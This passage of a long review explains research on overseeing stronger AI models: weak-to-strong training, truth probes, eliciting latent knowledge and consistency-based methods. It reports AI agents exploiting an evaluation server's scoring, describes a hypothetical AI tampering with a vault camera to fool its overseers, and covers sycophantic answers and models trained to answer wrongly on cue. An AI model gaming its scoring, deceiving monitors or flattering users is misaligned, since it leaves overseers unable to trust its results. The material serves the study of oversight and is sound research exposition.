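| BoolQ | 64.9% | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 21% | 27% | 35% |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.2%, below its own supervisor, although the same model could reach 89.9% with correct labels. The supervisors on BoolQ and SciQ were almost equally accurate, so label accuracy can't explain why the results differed. Something about the task, or which mistakes the supervisor made, must also matter. With a better supervisor, which scored 78.9% on BoolQ, the confidence loss reached a PGR of 33%, compared with 18% for plain training.

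Lang, Huang and Li propose selective training, which uses the supervisor's labels for only some questions. They train a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. If the estimated probability is above 80%, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. Selective training beat the other methods on all three datasets, and much of the benefit came from the classifier. With the better supervisor, removing the classifier cut the PGR on CosmosQA from 45% to 21%, about the same as with plain training.

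But the classifier has to be trained on questions with known answers, because someone must mark whether the strong model got them right. Lang, Huang and Li used a separate dataset for this and found that the classifier still worked on other subjects and on harder questions. A developer would also need it to work on questions that nobody could mark.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The simplest way for a student model to outperform its supervisor is to average out the supervisor's random mistakes. If a supervisor labels 1,000 pairs of remedies as safe or dangerous to take together and gets 200 wrong, what the student learns depends on which pairs were mislabeled.

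If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors fall at random, no rule predicts them. Among 25 pairs that are dangerous for the same reason, about 20 will be labelled "dangerous" and five "safe". The student could match the five exceptions only by memorising them individually, so the easiest thing to learn is that all 25 are dangerous. Most of the labels will be wrong in only about one such group in 2,700. With enough examples, the student will be nearly 100% accurate.

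Now suppose the supervisor labels 800 pairs of prescription medicines correctly but believes herbal remedies are harmless. The other 200 pairs each combine a medicine with a herb that makes it dangerous, and the supervisor marks them all as safe. The rule "anything with a herb in it is safe" matches all of those labels. A student that fits its labels closely will learn the rule and score 80%, the same as its supervisor.

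If the ceiling is 100%, the PGR is close to 100% when the supervisor's errors are random and zero when they are systematic. If there are 100 errors of each kind, averaging removes the random errors, the student scores about 90% and the PGR is 50%. Extra labels from the same supervisor can help only with the random errors, and in the herb example they would add evidence for the false rule.

Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial version of the task. They built supervisors that used only some of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce their labels, including the mistakes. Students hardly improved on these supervisors. When they instead trained students on correct labels and randomly flipped the same proportion that the supervisors had got wrong, the students became much more accurate than their labels. They also added random errors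 to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the extra errors, which is what averaging out the random errors would achieve.

### What the student already represents

Small language models don't make random errors, so averaging can't fully explain the results on real tasks. The strong model's existing grasp of the task may explain the rest. If Burns and colleagues are right about this, the strong model needs only a few labels to pick out the right concept, but takes longer to learn the smaller model's peculiar mistakes.

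Two of their findings support this. Larger students repeated the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Training on the weak labels also made the truth easier to read from the student's activations. A probe trained with correct answers averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after that training. Training the whole model on correct answers reached 82%.

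Students can still learn the supervisor's mistakes if training continues. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. But finding that moment requires the correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched new labels from the supervisor gave a PGR about ten points below the best. Kenton and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a solver against a judge.

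*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains mathematically how a strong model could learn something its weak supervisor can't recognise. The paper analyses simple image classifiers, using pictures of dogs as an illustration. Some pictures show only the dog's face, which is easy to learn, some only its tail, which is harder, and some both. The weak model can use faces but not tails, so on pictures with only a tail it is right half the time, no better than chance.

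In pictures that show both a face and a tail, the weak model gives the right label because it recognises the face. From these labels, the strong model learns that tails also indicate dogs, and can then recognise dogs by their tails alone. If 30% of pictures showed only a tail, the supervisor could be at most 85% accurate, and the student could in principle reach 100%.

Oh and colleagues prove that the student's error can fall almost to zero when it has plenty of data and enough of the pictures contain both features. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) calls the share of such examples the overlap density and proves that it drives the gain. When Oh and colleagues trained a simulated student until it matched every label, its error rose back to about the supervisor's level, much as happened to the OpenAI students.

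The result depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. It effectively guesses on the tail-only pictures, so its errors there work like random noise. If it had consistently labelled those pictures "not a dog", its labels would have trained the student not to treat a tail as a sign of a dog, as with the herbal remedies. People make both kinds of error. A rater who has never heard of a drug will guess, but raters who share a misconception about it will all be wrong in the same direction. Weak-to-strong training should therefore work better where people lack knowledge than where they share misconceptions.

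### How disagreement relates to the gain

A student model has to disagree with its teacher somewhere to improve on it. Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the amount of disagreement equals the improvement. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) derives this result as a special case of a more general formula.

The task has numerical answers, and error is the average squared difference from the truth. The supervisor's answers are *g* = *f* + *e*, where *f* is the truth and *e* is the supervisor's error. Suppose that the student can represent the truth, and that it learns the function closest to *g* among those it can represent. The student then copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, *e*₁, and filters out the rest, *e*₂, so it ends with *f* + *e*₁.

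If the student can represent any weighted sum of the functions it can already represent, the two parts of the error are at right angles to each other in the geometrical sense, and Pythagoras' theorem applies:

|*e*|² = |*e*₁|² + |*e*₂|²

The left side is the supervisor's error and |*e*₁|² is the student's, so the improvement is |*e*₂|². The term *e*₂ is also the difference between the supervisor's answers and the student's. If the supervisor's average squared error is 5 and the average squared disagreement is 3, the student's error must be 2. This would be very useful because a developer can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers.

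The equality fails when the truth lies outside what the student can represent. The student then has some error *A* even after training on perfect labels, and the improvement is |*e*₂|² − *A*. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are all identical and only the truth differs. The squared disagreement is 1 in both, but the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other. A developer can't tell which situation applies from unlabelled data, however much they have.

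Li and Cai study which supervisors to learn from when several are available. Picking the most accurate one can be a mistake, because a supervisor whose large errors the student filters out is more useful than one whose small errors the student copies. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

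The remedy is to obtain some correct labels. The number needed to choose well among the candidate supervisors depends on how many candidates there are, not on the size of the student, so a small number may be enough. These proofs cover students such as a simple classifier trained on a model's fixed activations, but not fine-tuning of a whole network, which is how developers usually train language models.

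### Supervisors and students with the same blind spots

When a developer's previous model supervises the next one, both will have learned from much the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, measures how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 90%, that is 22 percentage points above 68%, out of a possible 32, which gives a similarity of about 0.69.

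Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong gains come in large part from knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks, so a student gains less from a supervisor that makes similar mistakes. They also found that models' mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how useful it is to a student. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice, because they produce no disagreement between supervisor and student for a developer to investigate.

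Another approach is to improve the weak labels before the strong model trains on them. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (January 2025), Lang, Huang and Li had copies of the strong model debate the questions, and gave the arguments to weak models that were learning to label those questions. They combined the labels from several weak models because a single small model makes poor use of long arguments. They then trained the strong model on the combined labels, and report better results on OpenAI's language benchmarks than with ordinary weak labels.

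Debate can be less reliable when it is combined with weak-to-strong training than when the supervisor's verdict is the final answer, because the student can still average out some of the supervisor's mistakes. But the arguments come from the strong model that will later be the student. If they persuade the supervisor of something false that the strong model already tends to assert, the supervisor's mistakes will become more like the student's. The remaining random errors would be easy to remove, but the shared errors would look like agreement between the supervisor and the student.

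### Questions that are unfamiliar to the supervisor

In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labelled questions of the same type as those it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, argue that people will often have to label unfamiliar material, as a radiologist does when reading scans from a new machine. They trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted photographs, testing 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the strong student trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak supervisor.

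They then tried three tasks in which the supervisor's training images came from different places or periods than the student's. Their proposed remedy, RAVEN, trains several weak supervisors from different random starting points. The student first learns from images on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each supervisor as it learns the task. The table shows accuracy under RAVEN with three supervisors and includes ordinary photographs for comparison.

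| Images | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife at new camera sites | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

When the material did not change, plain training recovered about 61% of the gap. On average across the three unfamiliar tasks, plain training recovered 2% and RAVEN recovered 16.1%. Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN as 55% better than the best alternative, which recovered 10.4%. That is correct as a ratio, but RAVEN still left about 84% of the gap.

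RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without access to any correct answers. That is encouraging, but RAVEN starts from examples on which the supervisors agree, and those supervisors differ only in their random initialization. If they shared a misconception, they would agree on the wrong labels, and RAVEN would treat those examples as easy.

A test on medical questions gave a similar result. The supervisor was trained on Indian medical exam questions, then labelled questions from the American exam, where it scored 25.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A 70-billion-parameter medical model trained on its labels reached 27.6%, and RAVEN raised this to 27.7%. The same model reached 36.4% with correct labels, but a supervisor that knows almost nothing about the questions can't do much to draw out what the student knows.

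### A limit that more data cannot remove

Label refinement uses the strong model to correct the supervisor's labels before training on them. The strong model is given a few of the supervisor's labelled examples, infers what kind of answer the task calls for, and generates new labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, neither this method nor training directly on the supervisor's labels converges on the right answers, even with unlimited data.

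They assume that a model's answers come from a mixture of hidden "concepts", which are roughly different ways of answering. Further training changes how often the model uses each concept, but not what it would say when using it. The weak labels should indicate which concept the developer wants, but they do so imperfectly because the supervisor has biases that the strong model can't identify in advance.

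Suppose a strong model can answer medical questions either like a careful pharmacist or like a typical internet forum, and the supervisor's examples lead it to answer like the pharmacist 90% of the time. A tenth of the refined labels will then reflect the forum, whether there are a thousand labels or a million. Plain training instead fails in this framework because the student ends up with a compromise between its original tendencies and the supervisor's labels. Since both are biased, the compromise will generally be biased too.

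Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that would converge on the truth by working backwards mathematically from the mixture, but they say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The proof doesn't establish how large the remaining error would be on a real task, and a small error might not matter. In their test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' labels. Refinement did better, but still did worse than training on high-quality answers.

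### Automated researchers and a PGR of 97%

AI agents achieved by far the highest reported PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 comparison between people and Claude, the company's own model. Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods, with a 4-billion-parameter open model as the student and a half-billion-parameter one as the supervisor. They reached a PGR of 23% on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total across the agents, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

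According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the task. Each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that evaluated its results. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that automating this kind of research is "already practical".

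The evaluation server makes the 97% hard to compare with earlier results. PGR depends on the correct answers, so agents that receive a score after each attempt get some information about the answer key, even if the student never trains on it. Over hundreds of hours, they can find methods that may work only for one dataset and one pair of models. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and it now sees designing evaluations that agents can't overfit as the main bottleneck. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

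The comparison with people is also uneven, because the agents spent far more hours on the problem than two people could in a week. The experiment is good evidence that agents can improve a method quickly when they can measure success, but weak evidence that any particular method would work on hard-to-check claims, for which nobody can build a server to measure success. Anthropic argues that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. That is true, but the solution would first have to work outside the dataset the agents used to find it.

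### How well small models stand in for people

All these experiments use small models in place of human supervisors, and Burns and colleagues identify two ways this may make the results too optimistic.

Future models may find human mistakes much easier to imitate than GPT-4 found the mistakes of a smaller model. Language models learn by predicting what people write, so an advanced model may represent "what a person would say" at least as clearly as "what is true". If both fit most of the labels, training could favour imitating people, because that also fits the mistaken labels. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the output of small models, and it was rather bad at it.

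Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, so that the student could match every label just by reading it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Real supervisors don't write their opinions into the question, but a model that could predict those opinions accurately would be in much the same position.

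The second concern is that these models learned from text full of human knowledge. GPT-4's training text probably included questions and answers very similar to the science questions in the test, written by people who knew the subject. The weak labels may only have had to bring out something it had already learned from people's writing. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out. The prompting results are consistent with this concern, since the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks when given five correct examples as they did after full training.

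Burns and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on pretraining examples of people doing the task, using vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a simple classifier built on the activations of one of these models. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, a PGR of about 41%. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without such examples. But the categories were ordinary objects that look different from one another, so images alone could have been enough for the model to learn to distinguish them. It is much less certain that a drug interaction no doctor has noticed would stand out as clearly in a language model's activations.

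Using people as the supervisors would test the use of small models more directly. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils, who are about eight years old, label the questions and then training the strongest available models on those labels. Adults could still mark the models' answers, and people, not a small model, would have made the mistakes in the labels.

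## Reading what a model represents as true from its internal activity

Weak-to-strong training changes a model in the hope that its outputs will match what it already represents as true. Researchers can also look for that information in the model's activations without changing the model.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Probing studies usually take the list for the last token, often a full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

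Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on this model in the usual way:

1. Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and label each one.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations *h* at one layer.
3. Find a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
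4. Test the probe on statements kept out of training.

The product *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation times its weight. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, *h* = (1.5, 0.5), with weights *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. Then *w*·*h* + *b* = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives the statement an 82% chance of being true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones. A simpler method, difference in means, sets *w* to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

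Both methods need labels, unlike probes based on consistency between a statement and its negation. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gives 0.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit meaningless labels on about 1,100 training statements, so only its results on new statements are informative. When Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's weights with random numbers in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the probes' AUROC on new statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The probes must therefore have been detecting something the model had learned.

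*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why a model that learns to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. Keeping track of accuracy therefore helps the model predict the next word. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false.

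### The diamond in the vault

A probe can pass every test on labelled statements and still fail on the questions people need it for. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if a proposed series of actions were carried out. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good.

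Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. They might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. Yet the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show.

The obvious remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal computation. People can supply correct answers only for simple situations, so developers would train on those and hope the reporter stays accurate in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the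 diamond is. The human simulator instead gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the list of actions.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| Situation | Can people label it correctly? | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
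| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and alters the video in a way nobody can detect | No | No | No | Yes |

The training examples all come from the first three rows, where both reporters are right, so the labels don't favour either one. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because whenever people label a situation correctly, their beliefs match the truth. If a situation like the one in the last row is added to the training data, people will label it "yes", and training will penalise the direct translator for being right.

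Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because training could produce the human simulator. They don't claim that it always would. Translation might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what happened.

A truth probe is a very simple reporter that only computes a weighted sum, so it can't simulate a person by itself. But the model may already represent what people would say, as Burns and colleagues worried could happen with weak-to-strong training, and a probe could read that as easily as the truth. If researchers trained a probe on established facts about medicines and applied it to the unusual combination the man with high blood pressure asks about, a high score might mean that the combination is safe, or only that most medical writers would assume it is.

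### Early evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2, an open model family now several generations old, using simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the 7-billion version, number statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

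A probe might do well by detecting likely text instead of true text. To check this, Marks and Tegmark used negated statements, where likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most likely country, which makes the sentence false. They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false statements. The truth probes must therefore have been detecting something other than likelihood. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not separate truth from common belief, because their statements were uncontroversial.

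### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept an answer in Bob's prompts only if it was the true sum with its first digit raised by one, such as 37 + 15 = 62.

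In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The best method ran each question once with each possible answer attached and gave the probe both sets of activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling (the PGR).

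The results behind this average varied widely by subject. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On two other sets of questions, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the PGR to mean much.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on questions like those in the training data. This rule doesn't require labels for the untrustworthy answers, so a developer could use it on questions nobody can check.

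The experiment favoured the probes in one respect, because each model had to keep the right answers available for Alice and was therefore trained to retain the knowledge the probes were meant to detect. Most of the models also had only light fine-tuning. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method's PGR fell from 76% to 69%. Both figures exclude the largest model.

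The experiment also doesn't show which of the two reporters a probe resembles. With Alice in the prompt, the labels fit both "the right answer" and "what this model is about to output", and the probes mostly learned the first. In the vault, the labels fit both the right answer and what people would believe. Mallen and colleagues didn't test that second possibility with the quirky models, because they knew the right answers to all the questions.

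Another approach is to flag suspicious cases without recovering the right answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, describes the goal as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that someone will make it look as if it stayed. Mallen and colleagues tried this by recording the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measuring how far each new set of scores was from the usual pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

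The detector might partly have been reacting to the name "Bob". It did less well on the three sets of questions where the model's answers hardly differed between Alice and Bob, which suggests that it mostly detected when the model was answering wrongly. But it still scored well above chance on those sets, so the name may have helped. A real case of tampering wouldn't come with such a consistent marker.

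### Harder questions and other kinds of truth

Later researchers tested whether a truth direction found with one kind of statement works for others. Poulis and colleagues varied how many steps it takes to work out whether a statement is true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth, using definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also collected sycophantic answers by asking Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, asking each one again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer.

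| Statements in the test | Training statements for the transferred probe | AUROC, transferred probe | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts about cities (Poulis and colleagues) | One-step arithmetic | 0.96 | Nearly 1 |
| How many of five cities are in a country (Poulis and colleagues) | The same with two cities | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Sycophantic answers (Ying and colleagues) | Ordinary true and false statements | About 0.55 | Above 0.95 |

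Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among the five ordinary kinds of truth but barely beat guessing on the sycophantic answers. A single probe trained on all the kinds together, including the sycophantic answers, did well on all of them. So a general truth direction exists in this model, but training on ordinary facts won't necessarily find it. Finding it took labelled examples of sycophancy, which people can produce only for questions they can answer.

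Ying and colleagues also measured how closely the directions of two probes align, counting only the ways in which the activations vary in practice. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred to new kinds of questions. But calculating it requires a second probe trained on labels for the new kind of question, so developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on questions that nobody can label.

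Training a model as a chatbot seems to make its sycophancy harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 before chatbot training and 0.62 after it. If the man asking about painkillers mentions that he thinks the combination is safe and the chatbot goes along with him, such a probe may well miss the sycophancy.

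The counting results also suggest that a probe can fail because the model has not yet computed the answer. For example, a model reading a list of five cities may not have finished counting them when it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues could not separate the effect of a statement's length from that of its difficulty, and they tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the experiment can't show how often a model could have answered correctly when the probe failed.

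### Rewording and model size

A change in wording can make a probe systematically wrong. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to zero because the probes classified true statements as false and false ones as true. They had probably learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, which indicates truth in a plain statement but falsehood in a negated one. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

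A short instruction can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the instruction. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore lose much of its accuracy when a user asks the model a question, though the loss varied a lot between layers and tasks.

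Bao and colleagues found that probes generalized better to negated statements in more capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements in six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred in none of the six subjects for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some of the successful probes may have been only slightly better than guessing.

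*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a paper by Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), found no such advantage for larger models. They added typing errors to statements, rearranged their word order or translated them into French and Spanish, and trained a new probe on each altered version. If a new probe can't separate true statements from false ones, the model's representation has probably become less clear, and the problem isn't just that the old probe no longer fits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Performance fell even more when they asked the model directly whether a statement was true.

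The largest model Haller and colleagues tested, with 70 billion parameters, lost accuracy fastest as the text became more unusual. The slope of AUROC against how unusual the text was came to −1.53 for that model and −0.07 for a 4-billion-parameter model from Google. These slopes are rather unstable, though. For one combination of model, probe type and benchmark, Haller and colleagues report −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. They also tested only one model with 70 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence that larger models are generally more fragile.

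The two papers can both be right because they test different things. Bao and colleagues asked whether one direction works for both plain and negated statements. Haller and colleagues asked whether any direction works after a change in wording, and found that negation did no harm if they trained a new probe. A small model may therefore separate true from false along different directions for plain and negated statements, while a larger one uses a shared direction that still becomes less reliable when the text contains typos.

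Even an imperfect probe can be useful as a filter. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were right. Keeping only the answers that a probe rated as probably true, 80.3% of the total, raised accuracy to 64.1%. That means the probe removed only about 35% of the wrong answers, along with 7% of the right ones.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

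An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. The direction the probe finds might be a by-product of some other computation, in which case it could stop tracking the truth on new questions without affecting the model's answers. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

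Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They swapped individual activations for those from a second run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Swapping the activations at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to answer TRUE, which suggested that it stored the statement's truth there.

Next they added a truth direction to these activations, using statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. To measure the effect, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE:

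effect = (false statements after the change − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before)

If this difference averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raises it to 0.4 for false statements, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that, after the change, the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. It includes the reverse test, in which Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction from true statements. Logistic regression is the four-step method described earlier.

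| Probe's training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well but had very different effects on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to avoid interference from other features, which helps the probe sort statements but moves its direction away from the one the model uses. A developer therefore can't infer from a probe's accuracy that the model relies on what the probe reads.

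In the last row, the direction for likely text changed the model's answers a great deal, although it was a poor guide to truth in general. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated among the Spanish statements (0.95), which may explain part of the effect. An intervention that changes the output shows that the model uses the direction for something, but not necessarily for representing truth.

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect ordinary answers as well as true-or-false verdicts. They trained one probe on several kinds of statement to find a general direction. After removing that direction from the activations, they trained new probes to find directions each specific to one kind of statement. They then shifted Llama-8B's activations along each direction while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the right answer with that of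 a wrong one. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

These effects are small, and are mostly changes in the model's confidence in answers it already preferred. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for making it more truthful. The result is also a reason for caution about monitoring, because the direction that separates true from false across the most subjects may not be one the model uses when it answers.

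Intervention experiments also leave the vault problem unsolved. If a direction represents "people believe this" instead of "this is true", adding it would still make the model answer TRUE to a statement about Spanish vocabulary. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements on which people are wrong and the model is right, and an independent way to confirm both.

### What a score means if the model has no beliefs

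Researchers often describe a truth probe as reading what a model believes. Whether a language model has beliefs affects what people can conclude when a probe contradicts the model's answer. If the probe reads a belief, the model is stating something it believes is false, and its internal activity contains a better answer to recover. If the probe reads only a pattern that usually accompanies true statements, the disagreement is a reason to check the answer but not evidence that the model has a better one.

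The experiments support the second reading in many cases. Haller and colleagues found that typing errors weakened the separation between true and false statements, even for questions the model normally answers correctly. A belief that Paris is in France shouldn't depend on spelling. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. Calling a direction a "belief" is easier to justify when it still separates true from false statements after they are reworded, and when changing it changes the model's answers, as happened in the middle layers of some models on simple facts. Researchers have not shown this for a claim whose truth they could not check.

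## Finding true answers by consistency, without labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from statements that people had labelled true or false. A probe may learn people's labelling mistakes, and nobody can reliably label claims that are hard to check. Some researchers have tried to do without labels by looking for consistent answers, since true statements never contradict one another and mistaken ones often do.

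### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Collin Burns went on to lead the OpenAI work on weak-to-strong training. CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores:

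1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with the answer "No" (*x*⁻). One of the two texts is true, but the method doesn't use that information.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations for the last token.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average for all the "No" texts from each "No" text.
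4. Train a probe that converts activations into a probability *p* that the text is true, choosing the weights that make the average loss as small as possible.
5. Answer a new question by averaging *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). An average above 0.5 means yes.

The loss for one question is:

loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min[*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)]²

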